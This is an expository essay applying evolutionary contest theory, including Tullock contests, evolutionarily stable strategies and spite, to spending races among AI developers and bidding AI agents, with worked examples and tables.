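# Predicting wasteful escalation in AI competition with evolutionary contest models

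## Contests, prizes and what AI systems compete for

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every contestant pays for its effort whether or not it wins. Lawsuits, election campaigns and bids to host the Olympic Games are examples. Contest theory studies how much people spend in contests. Evolutionary contest theory studies how much they end up spending if nobody works out the best amount and contestants copy whoever seems to be doing well.

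The companies that develop the most capable AI models spend heavily to win computing power, users and markets from one another, and AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) have started to bid against each other for resources. In evolutionary contest theory, such spending can grow beyond what is good for the contestants, and even beyond the value of the prize. The theorems behind this claim are about abstract contestants, so applying them to AI requires deciding who the contestants are, what the prize is and what gets copied.

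### Tullock's contest

A model of a contest needs contestants, a set of actions open to each, a cost for each action, a prize, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning. That is the list Corchón gives in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field. The most common choice of rule comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who proposed it in 1980:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

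In a contest with n contestants, contestant i spends x_i and has probability p_i of winning. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. With r = 0, spending makes no difference. If one contestant spends 20 and its only rival spends 10, the bigger spender wins about 59% of the time with r = 0.5, about 67% with r = 1 and 80% with r = 2.

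The formula also covers competitions that nobody wins outright, because p_i can stand for either a fraction of the prize or the probability of winning it. In a share contest, the contestants divide the prize in proportion to their spending. In a lottery contest, one contestant takes the whole prize, and each contestant's probability of winning is proportional to its spending. A contestant that cares only about its average return will spend the same amount in both.

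Tullock's formula is used partly for convenience and partly because Stergios Skaperdas proved that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions. Most of the conditions are mild: spending more raises a contestant's chance, the contestants' identities do not matter, and counting in cents instead of dollars changes nothing. A more doubtful condition is that if a contestant drops out, the chances of the others must keep the same proportions to each other. Corchón constructs a three-team football league in which this fails, because the first team always beats the second but sometimes loses to the third. The first team wins the league half the time when all three play, but every time when the third is absent. An AI market could break the condition in a similar way if one developer's exit sent nearly all of its customers to the developer with the most similar product.

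Economists usually derive a prediction from the formula by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no contestant can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. Contestant i's payoff is p_i V − x_i, where p_i is its chance of winning, V is the value of the prize and x_i is what it spends. If all n contestants spend the same amount x and one of them spends a dollar more, its chance of winning rises slightly. Differentiating Tullock's formula gives an increase of r(n − 1)/(n²x), and multiplying by V gives the value of that increase in dollars. The contestant has no reason to change its spending when this gain equals the extra dollar, so r(n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1.

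Solving for x shows that each contestant spends (n − 1)rV/n², so together they spend (n − 1)rV/n. This standard result, restated in *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019), holds as long as r is no larger than n/(n − 1). For a prize worth 100 and r = 1, the spending is as follows.

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
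| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

The first row is easy to check. If one contestant spends 25, the other earns 25 by matching it, about 24.5 by spending 30 and about 24.4 by spending 20. As more contestants join, each spends less and earns less, but total spending rises.

Two contestants could do far better by agreeing to spend 5 each. Each would still win half the time and would keep 45 on average. But either could then raise its spending to about 17 and expect a payoff of about 60. So even contestants who calculate perfectly spend a lot of money without changing anyone's chances of winning.

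### Why self-interested contestants stop at the prize

Dissipation is the contestants' total spending divided by the value of the prize, so the dissipation in the table is 50%, 66.7% and 80%. Overdissipation is dissipation above 100%, when the contestants together spend more than the prize is worth.

In a Nash equilibrium, contestants cannot together spend more than the prize is worth. Suppose three contestants each spend 40 on a prize of 100. Each gets back 33.3 on average, a third of the prize, and so loses 6.7. Any one of them would do better by spending nothing, so this is not an equilibrium. As Leininger (2008) points out in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, whenever total spending exceeds the prize, at least one contestant has a negative payoff and could avoid the loss by spending nothing.

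With two contestants and r = 2, each spends 50, so their total reaches the limit, which is the value of the prize, and neither expects to gain anything. If r is higher still, there is no single amount that every contestant is content to keep spending, so they randomise. In a particular round they may all happen to spend a lot and together exceed the value of the prize, but their average total does not exceed it. Overspending in a single round can also happen when contestants decide at random whether to enter and too many do. One expensive round in which everybody lost money is therefore compatible with self-interested players who were right on average.

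Before Tullock, many economists assumed that competitors would spend the full value of the prize. His formula predicts less spending in most cases, and sometimes much less. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, a Tullock contest leaves some of the prize unspent even with an unlimited number of rivals. In the notation above, dissipation approaches r as n grows, so with r = 0.5 about half of the prize's value remains when there are many competitors.

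The ceiling depends on two assumptions. The first is that contestants judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) drops this assumption and studies players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. Overdissipation then becomes possible, and more contestants enter. However, when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, a further increase lowers effort. The second assumption is that contestants choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that overdissipation can also be stable without this assumption.

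### Overdissipation is not the same as waste

Dissipation compares spending with the prize, so it does not measure whether the spending benefited anyone. Waste here means spending that moves value between contestants without adding any for anyone.

Waste and overdissipation can each occur without the other. Suppose two companies each spend 25 on advertisements that only shuffle a fixed set of customers worth 100. Dissipation is 50%, but all of the spending is waste. Now suppose they each spend 60 on research to win a market worth 100 to them, and the research gives the public medicines worth 500. Dissipation is 120%, but the public benefit far exceeds the spending. Corchón makes a similar distinction between fights over monopoly rights, which a planner who cared about social welfare would stop, and contests in research and development, which the planner might subsidise.

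Cryptocurrency "miners" already compete with computing power, running computers to win the right to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger and collect a reward. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) models mining as a Tullock contest and cites an estimate that one cryptocurrency transaction uses about 80,000 times as much energy as a credit card transaction. A miner who adds machines gains mostly at the expense of other miners. The electricity is not necessarily all wasted, however, because the computation also makes the ledger harder to tamper with.

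Payments to outsiders complicate the accounting further. If an AI company overpays for data centre space, the landlord gains what the company loses. The full payment counts towards dissipation, but society loses only the chips, power and labour used to move value from one party to another.

### Selection without calculation

Nash equilibrium is demanding if taken literally, because few managers solve equations before setting a budget. The economist Armen Alchian offered one reply in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that economists can often predict which behaviour will become common without assuming that anyone calculates, because profitable firms survive and firms that make losses go out of business.

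His example is a crowd of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving later on, although none of them planned their route. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the pattern would change even if every traveller picked the same road as before.

Alchian then added imitation. Firms that cannot tell which action is best copy what successful firms have in common, such as a usual markup or a "proper" advertising budget. They copy imperfectly, and some of the mistakes turn out to be improvements. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

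Alchian's test of survival is whether a firm makes a profit, which is an absolute standard, but he also wrote that what counts is a firm's position "relative to actual competitors", as in a race where the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. The two standards favour the same firms in many markets, but they can favour different contestants in a contest, because a contestant can improve its relative position by hurting itself a little and its rivals more.

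A long winning record can also come from luck, so anyone who copies the winner's habits may be copying nothing useful. Alchian illustrated this with a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

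Later work on evolution in contests deliberately leaves open what spreads. Leininger's 2008 paper calls it a "standard of behavior" and allows it to spread through learning, imitation or reproduction. Applying this to AI is an interpretation, but a fairly natural one. A bidding strategy can spread when users copy the instructions of an agent that won. A model can spread when developers build new versions of the one that beat its rivals and retire the rest. A company policy, such as booking computing capacity years before the demand exists, can spread when other boards see it work. The argument does not require the model itself to have a goal of winning. A lineage is a line of AI systems or strategies with a common origin that people copy, retrain or abandon as a unit.

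### Developers and agents

AI competition takes place at two levels. At the upper level, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI spend money on chips, research and attracting customers. At the lower level, AI agents bid or compete on behalf of the people and companies that use them.

Access to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models, is a prize for developers when compute is scarce. They compete for it by trying to get ahead of other buyers, above all by raising capital early. Buying a chip at a posted price is not itself a contest, since a buyer who gets no chip pays nothing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each faced the risk that the other would sell shares to the public first and gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent.

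Once a developer has compute, it stakes that compute in the next contest, which is for users. The prize is the revenue that customers will bring for as long as they stay, and developers compete for it by spending on better models, spare capacity and lower prices. Anthropic's share prospectus shows how closely this fits the definition of a contest, in which competitors pay whether or not they win. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of its cloud bill however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

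Companies competing for a market want a leading position and the profits that come with it, and they spend mainly on research to get there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as tying the whole business plan to AI that improves AI, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race formally. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable, and its chance of winning a commercial prize depends on when it and its rivals reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs complete the last stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. They go faster partly because of the contest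 and partly because each lab ignores most of the risk of catastrophe that its speed imposes on the others. The model assumes that each lab chooses its best response out of self-interest, so it does not cover what happens when labs copy winners.

AI agents can compete in almost exactly the textbook contest. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on language models bid for a resource of fixed size, such as network capacity. Every agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. If an agent values each unit of the resource equally, its payoff is exactly that of a share contest with r = 1. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the Nash formula gives a bid of 0.5 for each. Agents can also compete for users and markets, for instance when sellers' agents pursue the same buyer. The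 prize is then the sale, and the spending is the money and computing time each agent uses to pursue it.

Selection probably works faster among agents than among developers. There are few leading developers, and the effects of a bad decision about data centres may take years to appear. An agent may compete many times a day, and copying its instructions costs almost nothing. The two levels are also connected financially. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, so when an agent runs longer to beat a rival agent, its owner pays for the extra computing time and the developer earns more revenue.

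## How selection on relative success raises spending

Contestants who copy whoever is doing best end up spending more than self-interested contestants would. Extra spending always hurts rivals, because it raises the spender's chance of winning by lowering theirs. Self-interested contestants ignore that harm when they choose how much to spend. But when contestants copy the leader, the harm pushes spending up even if nobody has thought about it, because hurting rivals helps a contestant come out ahead and be copied.

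### Stability in a small population

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, in work on animal conflict. By their definition, a strategy is stable if, once everyone uses it, a small group using a different strategy cannot spread. They assumed an infinite population, in which such a group can be too small to affect anyone else's payoff. A strategy that is stable by this definition is also a Nash equilibrium.

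A market with a handful of competitors is very different from an infinite population, so Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the ESS test to finite populations, where the smallest possible group of deviators is one. Suppose everyone uses the strategy x* and one contestant switches to another. Then x* is a finite-population ESS if the deviator never earns more than the others do after the switch. The test for a Nash equilibrium instead compares the deviator's earnings before and after the switch.

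Let D(x) be the payoff of one contestant that spends x, minus the payoff of each of the others, who spend x*. If that contestant also spends x*, everybody earns the same and D is zero. Under Schaffer's condition, D is never above zero, so it reaches its maximum at x*. A contestant that wanted to maximise its relative payoff, meaning its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others, would therefore choose x*. Leininger notes that an ESS is thus a Nash equilibrium of a different game, the "beat-the-average" game of the economists Martin Shubik and Richard Levitan.

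As with Alchian's firms, contestants can end up behaving this way without intending to. Schaffer calls such behaviour spiteful, meaning that a contestant accepts a loss to impose a larger one on a rival. He found that spite is strongest in small populations, where one contestant's actions have the most effect on the others' average.

### From 25 each to 50 each

When two contestants compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, each spends 25 and keeps 25 in the Nash equilibrium. If one raises its spending to 35, its share of the prize becomes 35/60, or 58.3, and it keeps 23.3. The other contestant's share falls to 41.7, so it keeps 16.7. The deviator has lowered its own payoff by 1.7 and its rival's by 8.3. Because the deviator finishes ahead, anyone who looks only at the final results will copy it.

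Once both contestants spend 35, each keeps 15. Either could keep 16.7 by returning to 25, so a self-interested contestant would spend less. But its rival would then keep 23.3, and observers would copy the rival. A contestant that goes up to 45 instead keeps more than its rival, as the table shows.

| Rival spends | Deviator spends | Deviator keeps | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
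| 35 | 45 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 45 | 50 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 60 | −5.5 | −4.5 |

The process stops when both spend 50 and neither makes a profit. A contestant that cuts its spending to 40 raises its profit from 0 to 4.4, but its rival then makes 5.6. A contestant that raises its spending to 60 loses more than its rival. In both cases, the contestant that changed its spending does worse than its rival, so nobody copies it.

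The process stops at 50 each because a contestant that moves away from that level falls behind its rival. If the deviator spends x and the rival spends y, the deviator's lead is (x − y)(100 − x − y)/(x + y). The bigger spender is therefore ahead when total spending is below 100 and behind when it is above 100. When the rival spends 50, a deviator that spends more pushes the total above 100, where the bigger spender is behind, and one that spends less brings the total below 100, where the smaller spender is behind.

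Spending 50 is safer than Schaffer's condition requires. Amir, Evstigneev and Potapova (2021) point out in *Unbeatable Strategies* that his condition only protects a strategy against a single deviator, while everyone else sticks to it. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* that with r = 1, a contestant that spends V/n never earns less than its rivals do on average, whatever they spend. In the example, if a contestant spends 50 and its rival spends 25, the contestant gains 16.7 and the rival gains 8.3. If the rival spends 90, the contestant loses 14.3 and the rival loses 25.7.

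Selection can also act on what contestants want rather than directly on what they spend. In an example from Leininger's 2008 paper, one contestant wants money and the other wants to beat the first, and each chooses the spending that best serves its aim. With a prize of 100, the contestant that wants money spends 22.2 and keeps 11.1, while the one that wants to win spends 44.4 and keeps 22.2, twice as much. In a population of only two, the desire to beat the rival therefore spreads to both contestants, and each then spends 50, just as when selection acts on spending directly. If the model applies to AI, which its theorems don't establish, a developer who keeps whichever of two competing agents earned more could end up with agents that pursue rank, even without asking for that.

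The same thing happens when producers compete. In *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025) describe a company that has two plants making the same product and pays a bonus to the manager whose plant earns the higher profit. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each manager maximized their own plant's profit, each plant would make 30 units and earn 900. But whenever the price is above the unit cost, the plant that makes more units earns the higher profit, so managers who want the bonus make 45 units each. The price falls to 10 and both profits fall to zero. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin call this Schaffer's paradox.

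In this case, however, customers get 90 units at a price of 10 instead of 60 at a price of 40, so the lost profit is not waste. The loss also depends on how much each plant's sales lower the other's price. If the products are only partial substitutes, so that each unit sold lowers the other product's price by half as much as its own, the managers still make 45 units each, but each plant earns about 1,013, compared with 1,296 under ordinary profit-seeking.

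### The general theorem

The calculation for any number of contestants adds one term, the average loss of a contestant's rivals, to the calculation for Nash equilibrium. As before, when all n contestants spend x, an extra dollar raises a contestant's chance of winning by r(n − 1)/(n²x). The chances must add up to one, so its n − 1 rivals together lose the same amount, and each loses r/(n²x). A contestant that maximises relative payoff counts its own gain plus the average loss of its rivals, which add up to r/(nx). Multiplying this sum by the prize V and setting the result equal to the one-dollar cost gives rV/(nx) = 1, so x = rV/n.

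Hehenkamp and colleagues prove that there is exactly one evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) when selection compares all contestants in the contest with one another. Selection on relative success has less effect when the contestants belong to a larger pool. If n contestants compete for a prize worth V, each spends rV/n at the ESS, where r measures how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. Total spending is rV, which is n/(n − 1) times the Nash total. Dissipation, which is total spending divided by the prize, therefore equals r, and spending exceeds the prize only if r is above 1. With two contestants and a prize of 100, total spending is 100r at the ESS and 50r at the Nash equilibrium.

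| r | Nash total | Nash payoff to each | ESS total | ESS payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 150 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 200 | −50 |

With two contestants, selection on relative success doubles spending in every row, but raises it above the value of the prize only in the last two. Evidence that AI developers spend more than self-interest would justify would therefore not by itself show that they spend more than the prize is worth.

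In the row for r = 1.5, each contestant spends 75 and loses 25. If one of them spent nothing, it would avoid that loss, but its rival would take the whole prize for 75 and make a profit of 25. The contestant that quit would then be 25 behind its rival, so quitting would not spread.

The theorem also requires that no contestant can get ahead of the others by spending nothing. If one contestant does, the others share the prize and each keeps V/(n − 1) − rV/n. This amount is negative when r is above n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and 1.25 for five. The contestant who spent nothing then does better than the others, so the formula no longer gives an ESS, and highly decisive contests need a separate analysis.

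The requirement that r be above 1 also assumes that competing costs nothing beyond the spending that affects the outcome. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) adds a fixed entry cost and lets contestants decide how often to enter. It shows that if the entry cost counts as spending, overdissipation can occur for any r within the theorem's range, including values below 1. Suppose there are three contestants, a prize of 100, r = 0.75 and an entry cost of 20. In the ESS, all three enter and each spends another 25, so the total is 135 and each loses 11.7. A contestant that stayed out would lose nothing, but the other two would each make 5.

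Self-interested contestants in the same position would sometimes stay out, and their total spending would average less than the prize. This case seems relevant to AI because a developer has to pay for a large training run before it can win any customers. If that cost works like an entry fee, overdissipation can occur even when the contest is not very decisive.

### Who copies a loser?

Schaffer's condition identifies a state that a single deviator cannot upset, but it does not explain how contestants reach it. Sano (2006), in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*, describes a process that leads them there. In every period, the contestants see what everyone spent and earned. Some then copy one of the top earners, and occasionally one tries a random amount. If these experiments are rare, every contestant spends rV/n in nearly all periods, as the theorem predicts.

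Sano doubts that contestants would copy the top earner when r is above 1, because the top earner is then losing money. Even a contestant that cannot calculate knows that it can avoid a loss by spending nothing. He therefore changes the rule so that contestants copy the top earner only if it is not making a loss, and otherwise spend nothing. For r up to 1, this makes no difference. In the example with 50 each, no contestant ever has to copy one that is making a loss. For higher values of r, overdissipation no longer lasts. Instead, the contestants usually spend either V/n each, so that the total equals the prize, or nothing.

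Contestants can move fairly easily between full dissipation, where each spends V/n, and a state in which nobody spends. If everyone spends V/n and one contestant tries a little more, all of them may make losses and stop. Once nobody is spending, a contestant that tries a small amount wins the entire prize, and the others copy it. Sano thinks people would be especially quick to experiment when nobody else is spending to win the prize, which would make full dissipation the usual state. A large entry fee could discourage such experiments and favour the state in which nobody spends.

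The prediction that copying uses up the whole prize when r = 1 is therefore more secure than the prediction of overdissipation. Lasting overdissipation also requires somebody to pay for the losses and others to see a money-losing contestant as a success worth copying. A developer with patient investors might meet both conditions for years, but an agent whose owner checks its profit each month probably would not. Whether developers and markets judge success in relative terms is a separate empirical question.

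Duffy and colleagues tested the theory on 336 students, who competed in groups of four for shares of a prize of 100, with r = 1. Each player should spend 18.75 according to the Nash prediction and 25 according to the ESS. After each round there was a 10% chance that the experimenters would replace one player. In half the sessions they replaced whoever had earned least in that round, and in the other half they picked a player at random. The players knew which rule applied.

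After the first three replacements, players in the sessions with selection spent 25.00 on average (95% confidence interval 24.12 to 25.87), which fits the ESS prediction very well. But selection on relative success reduced spending compared with random replacement, where players spent 27.70 on average.

The theorem compares selection with perfect self-interest, but people in contest experiments usually spend far more than perfect self-interest would lead them to. A player who spends 25 does at least as well as the average of the others whether they spend too little or too much, so selection removes both kinds of mistake. New players behaved about the same under both rules, so the difference came mostly from who stayed in the game. Under selection, players who survived at least two replacements were on average 9 away from the ESS amount in their first stretch of play, while those who dropped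 out sooner were 18.5 away. If AI agents or their developers start out spending too much, selection could bring their spending down to the ESS in the same way.

### Is the prize larger than it looks?

Leininger, one of the three economists who proved the theorem, later argued that the term "overdissipation" is misleading here. A contestant that cares about its relative payoff gains the prize V by winning and also prevents a rival from getting it. If a rival wins, the average payoff of the contestant's rivals rises by V/(n − 1). Winning instead of losing therefore improves the contestant's relative payoff by V + V/(n − 1), or nV/(n − 1). With two contestants and a prize of 100, the difference is 200.

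The same stake arises in what economists call a transfer contest, where the losers pay for the winner's prize. An example is a political fight over a subsidy that the government finances by taxing the groups that don't get it. A group that stays out of the fight still pays the tax. Leininger proved that the ESS of an ordinary contest is identical to the Nash equilibrium of the corresponding transfer contest. Replacing V with nV/(n − 1) in the Nash formula (n − 1)rV/n² therefore gives rV/n, which is a quicker way to reach the theorem.

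If spending should be measured against the stake, there is no overdissipation, because total spending never exceeds the stake of nV/(n − 1). With two contestants and r = 1.5, for example, the total is 150, which is 75% of the stake of 200. Leininger calls the earlier debate about overdissipation "somewhat contrived". The choice of benchmark matters most when there are few contestants, since the stake is 200 with two contestants but 125 with five.

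He uses the larger figure because he sees nature as a closed system with no outside supply of prizes, so whatever one animal takes is no longer available to the rest. But the losers of an ordinary contest already get nothing. Also subtracting the prize from their payoff makes sense only if they had something before the contest and lost it.

If two developers each spend 75 to win new customers worth 100, and the loser keeps its existing business, together they spend 150 for 100 of revenue. Each expects to lose 25, so either would do better on average by staying out. The stake of 200 exists only when each developer's result is compared with the other's. Total spending is 75% of that stake, rather than 150% of the new revenue, but each developer's expected loss is still 25.

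Suppose instead that each developer already has customers worth 100 and the winner will end up with both groups, so the prize really is 200. Self-interested developers would also spend 75 each, because a developer that stayed out would lose its existing customers. Leininger is right in this case that spending of 150 is not overdissipation, although all of it may still be waste.

Even here, selection on relative success can cause overdissipation again. If the prize really is 200, then V in the theorem is 200, and each contestant spends 150 at the ESS, for a total of 300. A measure of dissipation among AI developers should therefore include in the prize any existing business a loser would forfeit, but not the value of coming out ahead of a rival.

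## How the number of rival lineages matters

The formula rV/n applies when contestants compare themselves only with the rivals they are competing against. But a shop may compete with its neighbour and still copy a shop in another town. So besides the contest size n, the model needs a pool size N, the number of contestants who compare success and copy one another's strategies. N can be much larger than n.

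Suppose each contest brings together n contestants picked at random from a pool of N. If one member of the pool deviates, any other contestant has only a chance of (n − 1)/(N − 1) of facing it, so most of the pool may never feel the harm it does. With that chance included in Schaffer's condition, Hehenkamp and colleagues prove that each contestant at the ESS spends

x = ((n − 1)/n²) × (N/(N − 1)) × rV

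as long as r is no larger than n/(n − 1). Without the middle term, this is the Nash formula. Selection on relative success therefore multiplies Nash spending by N/(N − 1). In contests between two, with a prize of 100 and r = 1, the Nash total is always 50, and the ESS total depends on the pool.

| Pool size N | Multiple of Nash spending | Total spending in each contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 |
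| 3 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 50.5 |

Leininger interprets the multiple another way. When selection acts on what contestants want, those in two-sided contests in a pool of N come to value each dollar their rival loses at 1/(N − 1) of a dollar of their own. That is a full dollar in a pool of two, 25 cents in a pool of five and about one cent in a pool of 100.

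A larger pool also raises the value of r needed for overdissipation. In two-sided contests, total spending exceeds the prize only if r is above 1 in a pool of two, 1.5 in a pool of four and 1.8 in a pool of ten.

If all rivals compete for the same prize, n and N change together, so an industry with fewer rivals does not spend more in total.

| Rivals in one contest (N = n) | Nash total | ESS total | Each spends at the ESS |
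|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 1 |

With fewer rivals, self-interested (Nash) contestants spend less in total, but total spending under selection on relative success stays the same. If mergers reduced five developers to two, the model predicts that self-interested developers would cut their total spending from 80 to 50, while developers under selection on relative success would still spend 100. The excess over Nash spending would therefore grow from 20 to 50.

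### Rivals inside the contest and comparators outside it

Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, separates the players who compete directly with a deviator from outsiders who only watch it and may copy it. When the deviator spends more, its direct competitors lose but the outsiders do not. The more outsiders there are, the less a contestant improves its relative payoff by hurting its rival.

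Suppose there are two separate markets, each with two contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 1, and that all four contestants spend 50. As before, a contestant that cuts its spending to 40 keeps 4.4, less than its rival's 5.6. But the two contestants in the other market still keep nothing, so the three who spend 50 keep an average of 1.9, less than the contestant that cut its spending. Spending falls until each contestant spends 33.3 and keeps 16.7.

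This assumes that people compare the average results of spending 40 and spending 50. If they copied only the highest earner, they would copy the rival that made 5.6, and the second market would not help.

Separate markets have the same effect on producers. In the earlier example, two managers competing for a bonus drove both plants' profits to zero. Ireland's condition implies that if there were a second, identical pair of plants in another market, and all four managers were compared with one another, each plant would make 33.75 units and earn about 759, most of the 900 it would earn under ordinary profit-seeking.

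Markets are rarely identical, so a firm usually can't copy how much a firm in another market produces. Ireland also considers firms that copy a rule for setting output based on the number of firms and the demand in their own market. The results still hold, but only if firms can work out the rule behind another firm's success. Ireland warns that a strategy may spread faster within a market than between markets, which would give rivals in the same market more influence than expected from their number alone.

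Sano's doubt about copying losers is also stronger when there are profitable outsiders to copy instead. In one of Ireland's examples, a deviator loses 1, its rival loses 10, and two players in another market earn 2 each. The deviator does better than the others' average of −2, so its strategy passes the test for spreading. But Ireland thinks it is asking a lot to expect profitable players to copy one that has gone bankrupt.

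### Uncertain and costly entry

Gu and colleagues also study contests in which the number of contestants isn't known in advance, because each of n potential contestants takes part with some fixed probability. Those who take part spend n/(n − 1) times the Nash amount, whatever that probability is. Unlike when the number of contestants is known, however, total spending depends on the number of rivals. If each potential contestant takes part half the time, with a prize of 100 and r = 1, expected total spending is 25 with two potential contestants, 40.6 with three and 63.3 with five. Spending is low with two because those who take part often have no opponent.

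When contestants choose whether to pay an entry cost, selection on relative success raises both entry and effort. In the earlier example with three contestants, r = 0.75 and an entry cost of 20, total spending at the ESS was 135. Self-interested contestants would each enter about 90% of the time and then spend 16.9 on top of the entry cost, so their total spending would average just below 100.

With r = 0.75, overdissipation occurs at any entry cost between about 8.3 and 60.7. The total peaks at 150 when the entry cost is 25. Above 25, contestants start to stay out, and above about 60.7 they enter too rarely for the total to exceed the prize.

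The formulas also imply a ceiling on total spending, including entry costs, of n/(n − 1) times the prize. For a prize of 100, the ceiling is 200 with two potential contestants, 150 with three and 125 with five. Unlike in the basic model, total overspending can therefore be larger in an industry with few rivals than in one with many. This result carries over to AI only if developers copy the decision to enter the race as well as the amount that successful rivals spend once they are in it. Otherwise, a large training run doesn't work like an entry cost in this model.

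### A hundred agents on five models

Applying the formula to AI requires a value for N, and several values can fit the same market. Suppose 100 agents compete in pairs, each pair for a prize of 100 with r = 1. The agents run on five base models, each made by a different developer and used by 20 agents. The agents belong to 50 owners, who have two each. N could be 100 (agents), 50 (owners) or 5 (base models), depending on what people copy.

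If owners copy instructions from any successful agent, one agent at a time, then N is 100 and the total in each contest is 50.5. If every owner gives both of its agents the same instructions, and those two agents never bid against each other, then N is 50 and the total is 51. Both totals are very close to the Nash level.

But a tendency to bid high may come from a model's training, which owners can't easily change. The developer can retrain the model, which changes all 20 agents built on it at once. If agents on the same model never compete with each other, N is 5 and the total is 62.5. If one company made two of the five models and trains both the same way, they form a single lineage and N falls to 4.

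The developers' own spending is a different contest, in which all five compete for the same customers. If they copy each other's budgets, n and N are both 5, and together they spend the full value of the prize.

The pool can also be much smaller than the market. Suppose a developer repeatedly has two versions of an agent bid against each other, keeps the one that earned more, and tests it against a new variation. N is then 2, and the agents' bids should approach 50 even if thousands of other agents exist. After release, an agent that bids 50 would keep 16.7 against an ordinary opponent that bids 25, when it could have kept 25 by matching that bid. Selection in the wider market should eventually correct this, but only if someone compares the agent with others outside the developer's own tests.

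Real agents have a similar structure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents and found that nearly all of them relied on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Selection would raise spending 3% above the Nash level if N were the number of agents, and 50% if N were the number of model families. Neither figure is a measurement, because the index describes products, not contests between them.

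According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, most agents combine a model from a leading AI company with outer software that organises the agent's work, so both ways of counting can apply to the same agent. A bidding rule written into the outer software can spread between agents, while a habit learned in training changes only when the model does.

### When copies of one lineage meet

Setting N = 5 assumed that agents running the same model never compete. If the 100 agents pair up at random, an agent faces a copy of its own model in 19 out of 99 contests. High spending in those contests doesn't help the lineage, because one copy gains only what the other loses.

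No theorem cited here covers this case directly, but Schaffer's test extends to it if a whole lineage deviates at once and people compare the average earnings of its copies with those of other agents. Let there be k lineages of equal size, and let s be the share of an agent's contests that are against its own copies. Suppose every agent spends x, and then one lineage raises its spending by a dollar per agent. Each copy gains (1 − s)rV/(4x), since the extra dollar achieves nothing against another copy. An agent from another lineage meets the deviating lineage in (1 − s)/(k − 1) of its contests, so it loses (1 − s)rV/(4x(k − 1)) on average. At the ESS, the gain and the loss add up to one dollar, which gives

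x = (1 − s) × (k/(k − 1)) × rV/4

With five lineages, a prize of 100 and r = 1, the results are as follows.

| Contests against copies | Each agent spends | Total in each contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 62.5 |
| 19 in 99 (random pairing) | 25.3 | 50.5 |
| Half | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| Nine in ten | 3.1 | 6.3 |

Random pairing gives 50.5, the same total as for 100 unrelated agents. A lineage with many copies gains from restraint because its copies stop wasting money against each other. But it also meets the other agents more often, so it can lower their average more by spending a lot. These effects cancel out whatever the lineage's size, so no group of agents can get ahead by switching together to a different amount. Shunda (2010) proves a similar result for contests in which only the winner pays its bid.

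Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) find the same cancellation in a model of animals that compete for territory (*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*). The population is divided into groups, and an animal that takes a larger territory has fewer offspring but leaves its neighbours with less. If the young tend to stay near home, neighbours are often relatives, which favours taking less. But the young also compete mostly with those neighbours' young, which favours taking more. These effects cancel, so the size of territory that evolves depends on the total population and not on how far the young move.

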